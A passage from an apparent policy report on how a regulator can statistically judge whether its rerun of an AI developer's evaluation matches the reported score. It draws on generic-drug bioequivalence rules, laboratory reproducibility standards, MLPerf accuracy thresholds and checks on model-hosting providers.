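Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the developer's and the regulator's runs in which the model got an item right, and the sum is over all items.

Using only each run's average score wastes most of this information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points between two conditions from three runs of each, although the evaluation had 5,000 problems. With three pairs of run scores, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.92, and the noise estimate is very uncertain. The paper acknowledges that a test on individual problems would have been stronger and would have needed no more model calls, but the researchers had not linked each problem's results across conditions.

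### Fixed items or a wider population

Whether repeat runs are worth the money also depends on what the parties want to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar items the test's makers could have written.

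Adding runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but for generalized accuracy it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether these items happened to be easier or harder than usual. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this matters by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs, so there was little run-to-run noise to average away. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

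They also found that a common shortcut, treating 99 problems run five times as 495 separate items, makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy and about twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy.

These results concern one model's score. For the difference between two scores, the choice of items matters only when the set-ups do better on different items. Suppose that 4% of all possible items are solvable only with the developer's prompt and another 4% only with the regulator's. The true difference is zero, but a test of 100 items may happen to contain six of one kind and two of the other. This sampling variation adds a standard error of 2.8 points that repeated runs cannot remove, so the test cannot support a margin below about 8.3 points for a claim about all possible items.

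Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general planning formula that separates the two sources of variation by replacing D with ω² + σ₁²/k₁ + σ₂²/k₂. The first term is the variance, across items, of the true difference between the two sides, and the other two are each side's run noise divided by its number of runs. In Miller's example with 198 items, increasing the runs from one to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but more runs could not reduce it below about 6.6. Wang found that run noise is usually the larger source of variation in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half that from the runs.

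A regulator checking whether a developer reported its score correctly needs to measure benchmark accuracy, and repeat runs are a good use of the budget. If the developer has instead concluded from the score that its model cannot help with some dangerous task, that conclusion covers more than the 100 items on the test, and the regulator would do better to spend the money on new items. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the declaration should state both the margin and which kind of accuracy it applies to.

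### Small tests and related items

The normal approximation behind all these formulas is poor for many specialised tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list several well-known evaluations with few items, including one with 15 competition mathematics problems and another with 75 machine-learning contests. They simulated 20,000 datasets for each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true value.

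In the small tests, normal intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also did badly. For a single score, two simple methods worked well at every test size: the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps some width even when the observed score is 0% or 100%, and a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every true score is equally likely. For paired comparisons in small tests, only a separate Bayesian method came close to its stated reliability. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of true scores, with varying degrees of correlation, and gives more weight to those that better predict the observed pattern of items on which the two results match or differ.

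A regulator could check whether the central 90% of these weighted candidates lies inside the margin. This does not guarantee a false-match risk of 5%, because Bowyer and colleagues averaged reliability over many possible true scores, but the guarantee has to hold at the edge of the margin. Their starting assumptions also allow the two sides' results to be unrelated or opposed, which is unlikely for two runs of one model. It would be sensible to test the method on simulated reruns first, and to declare its assumptions along with the margin.

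An exact calculation gives the smallest margin that any method should be able to support when two runs agree on every one of n items. If the developer's true score were higher than the regulator's by δ, the developer's run would beat the regulator's on any one item with an average probability of at least δ, so the chance of seeing no such item would be at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Limiting the risk of a false match to 5% requires (1 − δ)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Complete agreement on 20 items therefore rules out only differences of about 14 points or more. Complete agreement on five items, the most the International Network suggests setting aside for early checks, rules out only differences above about 45 points.

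A 5-point margin needs at least 59 items, even with complete agreement. The normal formula can give a sample size below this minimum, such as 35 items when discordance is 1%.

Related items reduce the information further. A reading test may ask 16 questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error of a score on DROP, one such test. Because the number of items needed grows with the square of the standard error, the test would need about nine times as many items for the same precision.

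In a rerun on fixed items, differences in difficulty between passages don't add error, but chance events that affect several items at once do. For example, an AI agent may break its own workspace early in a run and then fail every later task. The evaluator should then treat the whole group as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups reworded versions of the same question this way, and resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings. With few groups, the normal approximation is unreliable even after this correction. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped items, only a Bayesian model that included the groups stayed accurate at every size.

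### Scores near 0% or 100%

A margin in percentage points means different things at different scores. A fall from 62% to 57% is a modest change in what a model can do. A rise from 4% to 9% more than doubles its success rate, which could matter a great deal if the items are attempts to break into a computer network. A fall from 99% to 94% makes failures six times as common.

Scores near 0% or 100% also make a fixed margin easier to pass. If a model succeeds on 2% of items, two runs can disagree on only about 4% of them on average, so fewer than 140 items are enough for a 5-point margin. A rerun of that size has a good chance of passing, even though the margin would allow the true success rate to triple.

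One solution is to set the margin on the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Moving from 62% to 57% divides the odds by about 1.23. The same factor would allow a score of 4% to rise only to about 4.9%. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method can produce intervals for the ratio of two odds as well as for differences in points. But testing this stricter margin would take more than 4,000 items at a discordance rate of 4%. A regulator who cannot test that many items could instead declare a narrower margin in points for very low scores, based on the smallest rise that would change a decision.

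### Should the margin widen when there are few items?

The argument for widening the margin is that many small tests would otherwise never pass. A single run of 100 items cannot establish a match within 5 points at 10% discordance, and some of the most relevant safety tests are small because experts have to write and check every item. If regulators insisted on 5 points everywhere, developers might replace these tests with large sets of easy multiple-choice questions. Requiring a match within 9 points would still catch a missing tool or a badly degraded copy of the model. Singh accepts a wider margin as one option when there are too few items, provided the evaluator reports it.

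The argument against this is that the margin represents how large a difference must be to matter, while the number of items determines how small a difference the data can rule out. A 9-point discrepancy is no less serious because the benchmark has fewer items. The FDA's recommended margin for bioequivalence studies does not vary with study size, even though the studies submitted to it over 12 years had between 12 and 170 volunteers, according to a survey cited by Shen and colleagues.

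*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, shows how much the choice of margin can change the conclusion. It compared all 15 pairs of six tutor versions, with 530 dialogues per version. On the same data, only three pairs were equivalent with a 5-point margin, but all 15 were with a 10-point margin. One pair differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2, so it failed the narrower test and easily passed the wider one.

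Widening the margin whenever there are fewer items would also undo the reversal of the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator sets every margin at 2.93 standard errors so that identical set-ups have an 80% chance of matching. The scores would then match whenever the observed difference is below 1.28 standard errors, which is the same as getting a p-value above 20% in an ordinary significance test. A developer could again gain by offering fewer items, because a larger standard error would let larger differences count as a match.

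This seems to rule out tying the margin to the item count. A regulator may still have good reasons to use different margins for different evaluations, such as wanting only a rough check that the set-up works, but those reasons should not depend on the number of items. Accepting more risk would not help much either, since doubling the false-match risk to 10% would reduce the margin that 100 items support only from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

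When the question is about the developer's reported score, adding runs is usually the best way to gain precision. At 10% discordance, 100 items are enough for a 5-point margin with four runs per side. A 2-point margin would take 22 runs per side, which may be practical for short questions but not for agent tasks that take hours each.

Pooling several small tests also increases precision, but the pooled result covers only the average difference across them. Five tests of 100 items each would together support a margin of about 4.1 points for that average. If one test were off by 10 points and the other four matched exactly, the average would be off by only 2, and the pooled rerun would have about a 68% chance of matching within 5 points. Pooling is reasonable for tests of one narrow skill if the evaluator decides on it in advance. It is a poor way to combine biology and hacking tests, because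 a discrepancy in either could matter by itself.

If neither remedy is available, the evaluator should report the verdict as "undecided", along with the difference and its interval. This accurately describes what a small test can show. The evaluator can often predict this outcome before the rerun. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes that researchers might use a power calculation to conclude that an evaluation with few questions is not worth running on a particular pair of models. Similarly, a regulator could write down in advance the margin that matters and the smallest margin that the planned items and runs can support. If the second is larger, the regulator should ask the developer for more runs before anyone has seen the new score.

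## How drug regulators set their margins, and how well they have worked

A regulator can use power calculations to work out which margins a rerun can test, but someone still has to decide how large a difference matters. Drug regulators have decided this for thousands of generic medicines, usually by requiring that, on average, neither the generic nor the original deliver more than 20% less of the drug than the other. This limit matters because generics made up 69% of all prescriptions dispensed in the US in 2008, according to *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009).

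### What a bioequivalence study measures

The maker of a generic does not repeat the trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. It only has to show bioequivalence, a close match in how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast. In the usual design, healthy volunteers take one version, wait until the drug has left their bodies, and then take the other, with chance deciding the order. For most drugs, FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per dose. (An ANDA is an application to sell a generic.)

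The samples give a curve of drug concentration over time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure to the drug, and the peak concentration (Cmax) depends partly on how quickly the body absorbs it. For each measure, the statistician divides the generic's average by the original's and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. Both intervals have to lie between 80% and 125%.

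The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree common standards for medicines, sets strict study conditions in *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), also known as M13A. In a fasting study, volunteers go without food for at least eight hours, swallow the dose with 150 to 250 ml of water, and eat nothing for another four hours. Researchers also standardise posture and physical activity, because both can affect absorption. The two batches should not differ by more than 5% in measured drug content. If a study requires a fatty meal, FDA suggests a menu that includes eggs fried in butter, bacon and hash browns. These controls remove variation unrelated to the products, making any real difference between them easier to detect.

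The 80–125% limits come from FDA guidance, not US law. The guidance is not legally binding, and the agency can revise it without new legislation. Under the statute that the guidance quotes, a generic is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Read literally, that sounds like the ordinary significance test, with its faults. The EU could treat the word "consistent" in its Code of Practice the same way, by leaving the text alone and publishing numbers separately.

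### How the US rule developed

FDA tried two other rules before it settled on the present one. *History lessons* (Schütz, 2019), a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, traces one of them, the power approach, to a workshop in December 1971. FDA proposed the other, the 75/75 rule, for tricyclic antidepressants in 1978. Among other conditions, it required at least 75% of the volunteers to absorb more than 75% as much drug from the generic as from the original.

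The 75/75 rule judged volunteers individually, so its result depended partly on how much a person's blood levels vary between doses of the same product. If a person's exposure to a drug typically varied by 30% between doses, a generic identical to the original would fail the rule about 37% of the time in a study of 24 volunteers. If exposure varied by only 5%, a generic that delivered 20% too little of the drug would pass about 87% of the time.

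Schuirmann described the flaws of the power approach in 1987. In July 1992 FDA recommended his two one-sided tests instead, according to its 2022 draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*. In 2001 FDA revised its recommendations to add methods that compare how much the two products vary as well as their averages. One of these methods, individual bioequivalence, is no longer in regulatory use.

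FDA published the final version of its guidance on bioequivalence statistics on May 28, 2026 (FDA, 2026). It replaces the 2001 text and the December 2022 draft. The official notice of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) lists clarifications on sample size, outliers and events that disrupt a study, and more detail on drugs that need special limits. None of the listed changes alters the basic test.

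### Why the limits are 80% and 125%

The limits of 80% and 125% are symmetric as ratios, even though one is 20 points below 100% and the other is 25 points above. If a generic delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 1/0.8 = 125% as much as the generic. With limits of 80% and 120%, the result could depend on which product was on top of the fraction. A ratio of 122% would fail, but the same two products compared the other way round would give 82% and pass.

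Statisticians therefore work with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

ln(0.80) = −0.223 and ln(1.25) = +0.223

On this scale, the procedure is the same TOST as for a rerun, with a margin of 0.223 in each direction.

The 20% figure rests mainly on professional opinion. In a footnote to the 2022 draft, FDA explains that the limits generally reflect "a clinical judgment" that a product outside them should not reach the market, but cites no trial. The same limits apply to a broad range of drugs, although a 20% change in exposure is unlikely to matter equally for all of them.

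The rule is stricter than "within 20%" sounds, because the whole confidence interval has to fit within the margins. In a study of 24 volunteers with 20% variation between doses, the observed ratio has to lie between about 88% and 113%. A generic with a true ratio of 100% would pass about 97% of the time, compared with roughly 60% at a true ratio of 90% and only about 25% at 85%. Makers who want to avoid paying for a second study therefore have good reason to aim for 100%.

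Even a precise margin can be disputed. Schütz (2024), in *ICH M13A*, points out that the international guideline does not mention rounding. An interval from 79.995% to 125.005% fails if it is not rounded but passes if the statistician first rounds it to two decimal places. A declaration for an AI rerun could avoid this dispute by stating the rounding rule.

### Tighter limits for drugs where small errors do harm

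A drug has a narrow therapeutic index if a slightly low dose fails and a slightly high one is toxic. For these drugs, the European Medicines Agency narrows the limits to 90.00–111.11%. The lower limit allows a 10% reduction, and the upper limit is its reciprocal (1/0.90). The narrower limits always apply to AUC (total exposure), and also to Cmax (peak concentration) when the peak matters for safety, effectiveness or monitoring.

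FDA bases its limits on how much the original drug varies when the same person takes it repeatedly. Let μT and μR be the average log measurements for the generic and the original, and σWR the original's within-person standard deviation on the log scale. The generic has to satisfy:

(μT − μR)² / σWR² < (ln Δ)² / σW0²

The constants Δ and σW0 determine how tight the limits are. For drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin, FDA has used Δ = 1/0.9 and σW0 = 0.10. With these values, the log difference may be at most 1.054 × σWR. The generic therefore has to be very close to the original when the original's blood levels barely vary, because patients are used to steady exposure.

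The generic also has to pass the ordinary 80–125% test, so variability can never widen the limits beyond the standard ones. The applicant must also show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. Without this requirement, a generic could deliver the right amount on average but too much on some occasions and too little on others.

### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

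The opposite problem arises when one person's exposure to the original drug varies by 30% or more between doses. If it varies by 50%, a standard study of 24 volunteers can never pass, even if the two products are identical. A study would need about 80 volunteers to have an 80% chance of passing.

Regulators therefore allow wider limits for these drugs. The clinical justification is that patients taking the original already have large swings in exposure, apparently without harm, so a modest shift in the average should not hurt them.

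FDA's 2022 draft uses the same inequality as for narrow-index drugs, but with Δ = 1/0.8 and σW0 = 0.25, so the log difference may be up to 0.893 × σWR. These wider limits apply once σWR reaches 0.294, which corresponds to about 30% variation. The observed ratio must also be between 80% and 125%, which prevents a product with a clearly different average from passing just because the drug is highly variable.

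The European limits are exp(±0.76 × σWR). They stop widening when variation reaches 50%, and the observed ratio must again lie between 80% and 125%. The table gives the limits from these formulas.

| Kind of drug | Variation between doses | US limits | European limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow index | 5% | 94.9–105.4% | 90.0–111.1% |
| Narrow index | 10% | 90.0–111.1% | 90.0–111.1% |
| Narrow index | 20% | 81.2–123.2% | 90.0–111.1% |
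| Highly variable | 40% | 70.9–141.0% | 74.6–134.0% (Cmax only) |
| Highly variable | 50% | 65.6–152.4% | 69.8–143.2% (Cmax only) |
| Highly variable | 60% | 61.0–164.0% | 69.8–143.2% (Cmax only) |

The US is stricter than Europe for narrow-index drugs that vary very little and more lenient for those that vary more. For highly variable drugs, the US allows wider limits on both AUC and Cmax, while Europe allows them only on Cmax. *RSABE divergence post-ICH M13A* (2026), a guide for practitioners, reports that M13A did not remove this difference and that companies applying in both regions must still design their studies around it. ICH plans to cover both kinds of drug in another guideline, M13C. *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (Zhang, Tampal and Raines, September 2025) reported that M13C's technical draft was still in development and was expected to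 reach Step 2, the stage before public consultation, in June 2027.

The US limits also jump from 80–125% to about 77–130% when σWR reaches 0.294. An applicant near that threshold benefits if the original drug looks slightly more variable than it is. FDA's draft tells applicants to ensure that extreme values do not inflate the estimate of variability. Europe's formula avoids the jump because its constant gives limits of almost exactly 80–125% at 30% variation.

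The formulas that set wider limits for noisy drugs depend on how much the original drug varies within a person, which researchers have to measure by giving volunteers the original at least twice. Adding volunteers does not change this variation, so a company cannot get wider limits by running a smaller study. The wider limits are therefore consistent with the earlier conclusion that a margin should not widen when an evaluation has few items.

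The clinical justification does not apply well to AI. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack on 10% of attempts in one run and 18% in the next. This swing shows only that measuring the success rate takes more runs, not that a true rise from 10% to 18% would be harmless. An AI developer can also influence how noisy its own runs are, whereas a generic drug maker cannot make a competitor's drug more variable.

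### What has happened with approved generics

Davit and colleagues reviewed 12 years of FDA bioequivalence data on approved generics, covering 2,070 studies. According to GaBI Online's *FDA compared generic and innovator drugs*, generics differed from the original drugs by an average of 3.56% for AUC and 4.35% for Cmax. In nearly 98% of the studies, AUC differed by less than 10%.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In a study of 24 volunteers with 20% variation between doses, two identical products would appear to differ by about 4.6% on average. Many generics may therefore be closer to the originals than the figures suggest. The review covered only approved products, so its figures don't describe all the generics that companies try to make.

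These differences were in blood levels, but patients care about whether the medicine works. The review *Bioequivalence* quotes a 1990 statement that there was no evidence of a properly made, FDA-approved generic failing to match the original's effects. It adds that a literature search ten years later also found essentially none. The review argues that such failures would quickly become public in a competitive and litigious market such as the US. Companies that sell the originals have a motive to look for them.

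However, regulators have not always been able to look for failures themselves. In a document discussing reports of treatment failures with generics, FDA states that it lacks the resources to perform independent clinical studies and the authority to make companies do them. It did sponsor a study of a 300 mg generic of the antidepressant bupropion, and announced in 2012 that the tablet had failed. The maker withdrew it. FDA had approved the tablet using data from the 150 mg version. The case is a good argument for reruns, but it does not count against the 80–125% limits, because nobody had tested the 300 mg tablet against them before approval.

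### The evidence from epilepsy

Epilepsy is a demanding test of generics because a modest drop in the level of some drugs can bring back seizures. *Nocebo in Biosimilars and Generics in Neurology*, a systematic review, describes a 1992 double-blind randomised trial of phenytoin. Switching to a generic could raise blood levels of the drug, mostly without symptoms, although one patient had intolerable side effects. Three of the 13 patients withdrew because their seizures became more frequent, which the researchers could not attribute to changes in drug levels. One of the three was taking the generic, one was taking the brand, and one had problems on both.

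Other early double-blind trials, one with 23 children and one with 40 patients, found no loss of effectiveness after a switch. *Understanding patients' perspective in the use of generic antiepileptic drugs* cautions that the trials were small and studied different drugs, so they do not support general conclusions. Even if none of 40 patients had been harmed, the true rate of harm could have been as high as 7%.

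Two American crossover trials of lamotrigine, published in 2015 and 2016, are more informative. Each enrolled about 35 people with epilepsy. One compared the brand with a generic, and the other compared two generics chosen because they seemed especially different. In both trials, the confidence intervals for blood levels lay well inside 80–125%. The trial of two generics found no significant change in seizure frequency, but it was too small to rule out a rare harm.

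Studies based on patient records are less reassuring but harder to interpret. The nocebo review also covers a 2009 Canadian study, in which patients taking epilepsy drugs were more likely to switch back to the brand than patients taking drugs for other long-term conditions. For topiramate, 12.5% switched back. People who took several different generics of topiramate had more hospital admissions. The generics may have caused these results, but patients who expect a generic to fail may notice more problems, and people with unstable epilepsy may change products more often.

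Doses can also differ between the groups. In *Efficacy and safety of branded vs generic lacosamide in epilepsy*, which compared two groups of 30 patients, the branded group took an average of 275 mg a day and the generic group 168 mg. With a gap that large, comparing seizure rates cannot isolate the effect of a small difference between products. *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs* (Atif, Azeem and Sarwar, 2016) reviewed 68 articles and concluded that switching could lead to treatment failure, side effects and more frequent seizures. That is a reason for care with individual patients, but it does not show how often properly tested generics cause these problems.

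None of this evidence tests the 20% figure directly. Most approved generics are within a few percent of the original, so their good record mainly shows that differences of a few percent are safe. To learn whether a 20% difference is safe, researchers would have to give patients a product that delivered 80% or 125% of the usual exposure, which would be hard to justify in epilepsy.

The limits may still be too wide for some drugs, and this could have gone unnoticed because few products come near them. Narrowing them for every drug would be expensive. With limits of 90–111%, a study would need about 4.5 times as many volunteers to have the same chance of passing, and most of the extra money would be spent confirming the quality of products that are already good.

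Comparisons between generics support the same conclusion. Two generics at opposite ends of the permitted range could differ far more from each other than either does from the original. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* found that more than 80% of the generics it studied were bioequivalent to each other as well as to the original. It could not demonstrate equivalence for the rest, but it did not show that any of them differed. In the terms used for reruns, those comparisons were undecided rather than mismatches.

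### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI regulators should not copy drug regulators' ratio limits of 80–125%. If the original score was 62%, those limits would accept anything from about 50% to 77.5%. If it was 98%, they would accept 79%, although the model would be failing ten times as often. Ratios suit drug concentrations, which have no fixed upper limit and vary enormously between drugs. Evaluation scores run from 0% to 100%, and for most of that range a margin in percentage points is easier to interpret.

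FDA's approach to products such as skin creams is a closer precedent for comparing AI evaluation scores. Some of these products act where they are applied, so blood levels are of little use in judging whether they work. FDA may instead recommend treating patients with each version and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome is success or failure, FDA's draft guidance requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two success rates to lie within limits set in the guidance for that product.

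These studies also include a placebo group, and both versions have to beat the placebo. Otherwise, two creams that did nothing would count as equivalent. AI reruns can have the same problem. If a broken tool prevents a model from completing any task, the developer and the regulator will both get 0%, and their scores will match. A regulator could guard against this by also running a much weaker model, or the same model without its tools, and checking that it scores clearly lower than the original.

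A shared protocol may matter more than the margin. As of March 2026, FDA had 2,407 guidances for individual products, and 61% of them recommended a design for studies that measure drug levels in people's blood. Because everyone has already agreed on the dose, the meal and the timing of the samples, the drug margin only has to cover the differences that remain. The two sides of an AI rerun may not have agreed on their settings, and a margin wide enough to absorb the effects of different settings would also hide real discrepancies. It would be better to agree on the settings first and then use a narrower margin.

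In a drug study, the same researchers measure both products in the same volunteers within a short period. An AI developer may have run its evaluation months before the regulator runs its own, on a version of the model that no longer exists. Drug companies have to keep samples of both products for five years after a study. AI developers could similarly keep the exact model and settings that produced any score they report to a regulator.

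Some of the disclosure rules would be useful whatever the margin. Applicants must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures, so a company cannot run five studies and report only the one that passed. ICH also requires the report to include each volunteer's results and enough detail for somebody else to repeat the analysis. Similar rules for an AI evaluation would require disclosing every run and providing item-level results, which make paired comparisons possible.

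The clinical judgement behind the 20% margin is harder to replicate for AI evaluations. Doctors had long experience of adjusting doses and seeing the effects on patients, so they had some basis for thinking that a 20% change was usually tolerable. Nobody has comparable experience of how a 5-point difference in a hacking score affects the risk of an attack. An AI regulator can still choose a margin, but it should record its reasons and expect to revise the figure.

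The largest difference between drug studies and AI reruns is in the incentives. A drug regulator usually does not rerun the study. The generic maker plans it, pays for it and carries the burden of proof. It cannot sell the drug if the result is inconclusive, so it has a strong reason to recruit enough volunteers and follow the protocol closely. In an AI rerun, the regulator pays for the new measurements, while the developer controls access to the model and may already be selling it. Unless an undecided verdict has consequences for the developer, the developer has little reason to provide the extra runs needed to resolve it.

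## How laboratories, computing benchmarks and replication studies judge a repeat result

Drug regulators chose a margin by judgement and then required evidence that the true difference was smaller. Testing laboratories, hardware makers and academic researchers also have to decide whether a repeated measurement agrees with the original, and most use other rules. In the running example, each side runs 400 items once, the discordance rate is 10%, and the scores are 62% and 60%. The rules below do not all give the same answer on whether those scores match.

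### Testing laboratories and expected noise

The best-known laboratory rule comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The introduction to its *Precision of test methods* (1981) explains that tests on presumably identical materials in presumably identical circumstances generally give different results, because nobody can control every factor that affects them. The later ISO 5725 series tells laboratories how large a difference to expect from these factors.

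The repeatability limit applies when one laboratory tests the same material twice in quick succession, with the same equipment and operator:

r = 1.96 × √2 × s(r) ≈ 2.8 × s(r)

Here s(r) is the standard deviation of single results under those conditions. The √2 appears because the difference between two results varies more than either result does. If two results differ only because of noise, the difference will be less than r about 95% of the time.

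When the results come from different laboratories, the reproducibility limit replaces it:

R ≈ 2.8 × s(R), where s(R)² = s(L)² + s(r)²

The extra term, s(L), measures how much laboratories differ from each other on average. Estimating it takes a study in which many laboratories test the same material. Part 6 of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) covers how to use these limits to check whether results are acceptable. ISO confirmed it in 2022 and now has a replacement in draft. Part 2 covers how to estimate the standard deviations, and ISO published its third edition in December 2025.

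In the running example, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points from run noise. A single score therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the repeatability limit is about 3.1 points. The observed gap of 2 points is within that limit, so the scores agree.

However, a developer and a regulator are two different laboratories, so the reproducibility limit is the more natural choice. If many outside parties reran the evaluation and differences in their set-ups gave their true scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit would be about 6.4 points. Averaging more runs would lower it, but never below 5.6 points, because extra runs do not remove differences between set-ups.

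Both limits work like the ordinary significance test. A gap larger than the repeatability limit is equivalent to a p-value below 5%, and a smaller gap means only that chance could explain it. According to the 1981 text, if the difference between a result and a contract's specification is within random error, a true deviation "has not been established". This is weaker than saying the product meets the specification.

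A limit based on noise also lets larger true differences pass when the procedure is noisier. If the evaluation had 100 items instead of 400, the repeatability limit would double to 6.2 points. A true difference of 5 points would then pass about 65% of the time, compared with 11% for 400 items. With 4,000 items the limit would be about 1 point, and scores of 62% and 60% would no longer count as agreeing.

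A laboratory cannot widen the limit it has to meet by doing sloppy work, because s(r) and s(L), which set the limit, come from an earlier study of a standard method. AI evaluators could copy this by having many parties run the same benchmark and publishing the resulting limits. But the noise in an AI evaluation depends on the model as well as the method, so a limit measured on one model may be wrong for another.

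### Equivalence testing in the laboratory

Laboratories also have a standard based on how large a difference matters, E2935, from the American standards body ASTM International. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Evaluating Equivalence of Two Testing Processes* (published May 1, 2026), provides methods for deciding whether the true averages, variances or other properties of two sets of results differ by no more than predetermined limits. The keywords for the 2021 edition, since replaced, include the two one-sided tests.

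The standard is meant for laboratories that change an instrument, operator or procedure, or that transfer a method to a second laboratory. Method transfer resembles a rerun, in which a regulator tries to carry out the developer's procedure on its own equipment. The standard also gives guidance on how much data to collect and how to control the risk of a wrong decision.

Under E2935, as in the earlier worked rerun, the running example counts as a match within 5 points if the parties share item-by-item results. Unlike ISO's limits, this 5-point margin does not depend on the noise.

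Comparing variances could be useful for AI evaluations because a test of averages would not detect a difference in consistency. Two set-ups might have the same average score while one gives much more erratic results, for example because its tools sometimes time out.

A regulator could use both the ISO and the ASTM standards. In the earlier 4,000-item rerun, the 2-point gap was twice the repeatability limit, so an engineer might want to find the cause. The regulator could still declare that the results match within 5 points.

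### MLPerf and the fixed share of a reference score

MLPerf Inference is a set of benchmarks on which companies show how fast their systems run trained AI models. A company can gain speed by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which may make the answers worse. The industry group that runs the benchmarks, MLCommons, therefore sets a minimum accuracy. For most tasks listed in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a table covering rounds up to v4.0, the rule has the form:

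submitted score ≥ 0.99 × reference score

A benchmark submission must score at least 99% of a reference score, which is usually the same model's score at full numerical precision. For one image-classification task the reference is 76.46%, so a submission may score about three-quarters of a point lower. Some tasks also have a stricter version that requires 99.9% of the reference.

The running example fails if the regulator's score must be at least 99% of the developer's. The regulator would need at least 61.4%, which is 246 correct answers out of 400, two fewer than the developer's 248. At 99.9%, it would need at least 248.

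The 99% rule does not account for chance. Even if the two set-ups were identical, a single rerun would fail it about 35% of the time. This matters more for language models that sample their words at random than for tasks like image classification, where a system gives almost the same answers each time.

MLCommons has adapted the rule for newer models. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons kept the 99% threshold, measured against a reference that already stores its numbers at reduced precision. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, which joined in round v6.0, MLCommons (2026) ran the evaluations several times to find reliable thresholds and published each one as an absolute score:

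| Evaluation | Runs per item | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 3 | 84.68% |

More runs make an unlucky failure less likely for a system whose true accuracy is clearly above the minimum, but a system exactly at the minimum would still fail about half the time, however many runs it had. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* cites results from a later round, v6.1, retrieved in September 2026.

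The GPT-OSS rules also require the average length of a submission's output to be within 10% of the reference's. A system that cuts the model's reasoning short would be faster and might lose only a little accuracy, but the length check would detect it. AI regulators could adopt the same check.

Most of the accuracy targets are one-sided, because a submission is allowed to be more accurate than the reference. Image generation is an exception. For the model SDXL, the FID score, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, must fall between about 23.0 and 24.0. A regulator checking a dangerous capability cannot ignore higher scores either, since they may mean the developer understated what its model can do.

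MLPerf can use such a narrow tolerance because companies in its "closed" division have to use the same model as the reference, and MLCommons publishes code for running the whole benchmark. But a tolerance set as a percentage of the reference score is as awkward for AI evaluations in general as the drug regulators' ratio limits. It allows a score of 62% to fall by 0.6 points, and a score of 4% to fall by only 0.04 points.

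### Checks on companies that host models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run it. Many companies run such models and sell access to them. Since 2025, several programmes have tested whether these hosts reproduce the models' official results. These tests closely resemble a regulator's rerun.

Scores for the same model can differ widely between hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran a mathematics exam 32 times on GPT-OSS 120B at each host. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and a host that sells compressed models scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that did not apply the requested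 level of reasoning effort. After a fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

Something was clearly wrong at 36.7%, even without a margin. The programmes must also judge smaller gaps, and their methods differ.

Artificial Analysis launched a regular check, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, in August 2026. It compares each host's copy of a model with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself, using three evaluations: 500 tool-use tasks run three times, 250 hard academic questions run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run ten times. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* expresses the host's score as a percentage of the reference copy's score, with a 95% confidence interval. The host is "within range" if the interval includes 100%.

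This is the ordinary significance test again. In the running example, the regulator's score is 97% of the developer's. Using the item-by-item standard error, the interval runs from about 92% to 102%, which includes 100%, so the scores count as agreeing. A host with more erratic results would get a wider interval and so be more likely to fall within range. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in November with "tighter long context intervals". That should improve the measurements, but under this rule it could also push a host out of range even if its service had not changed.

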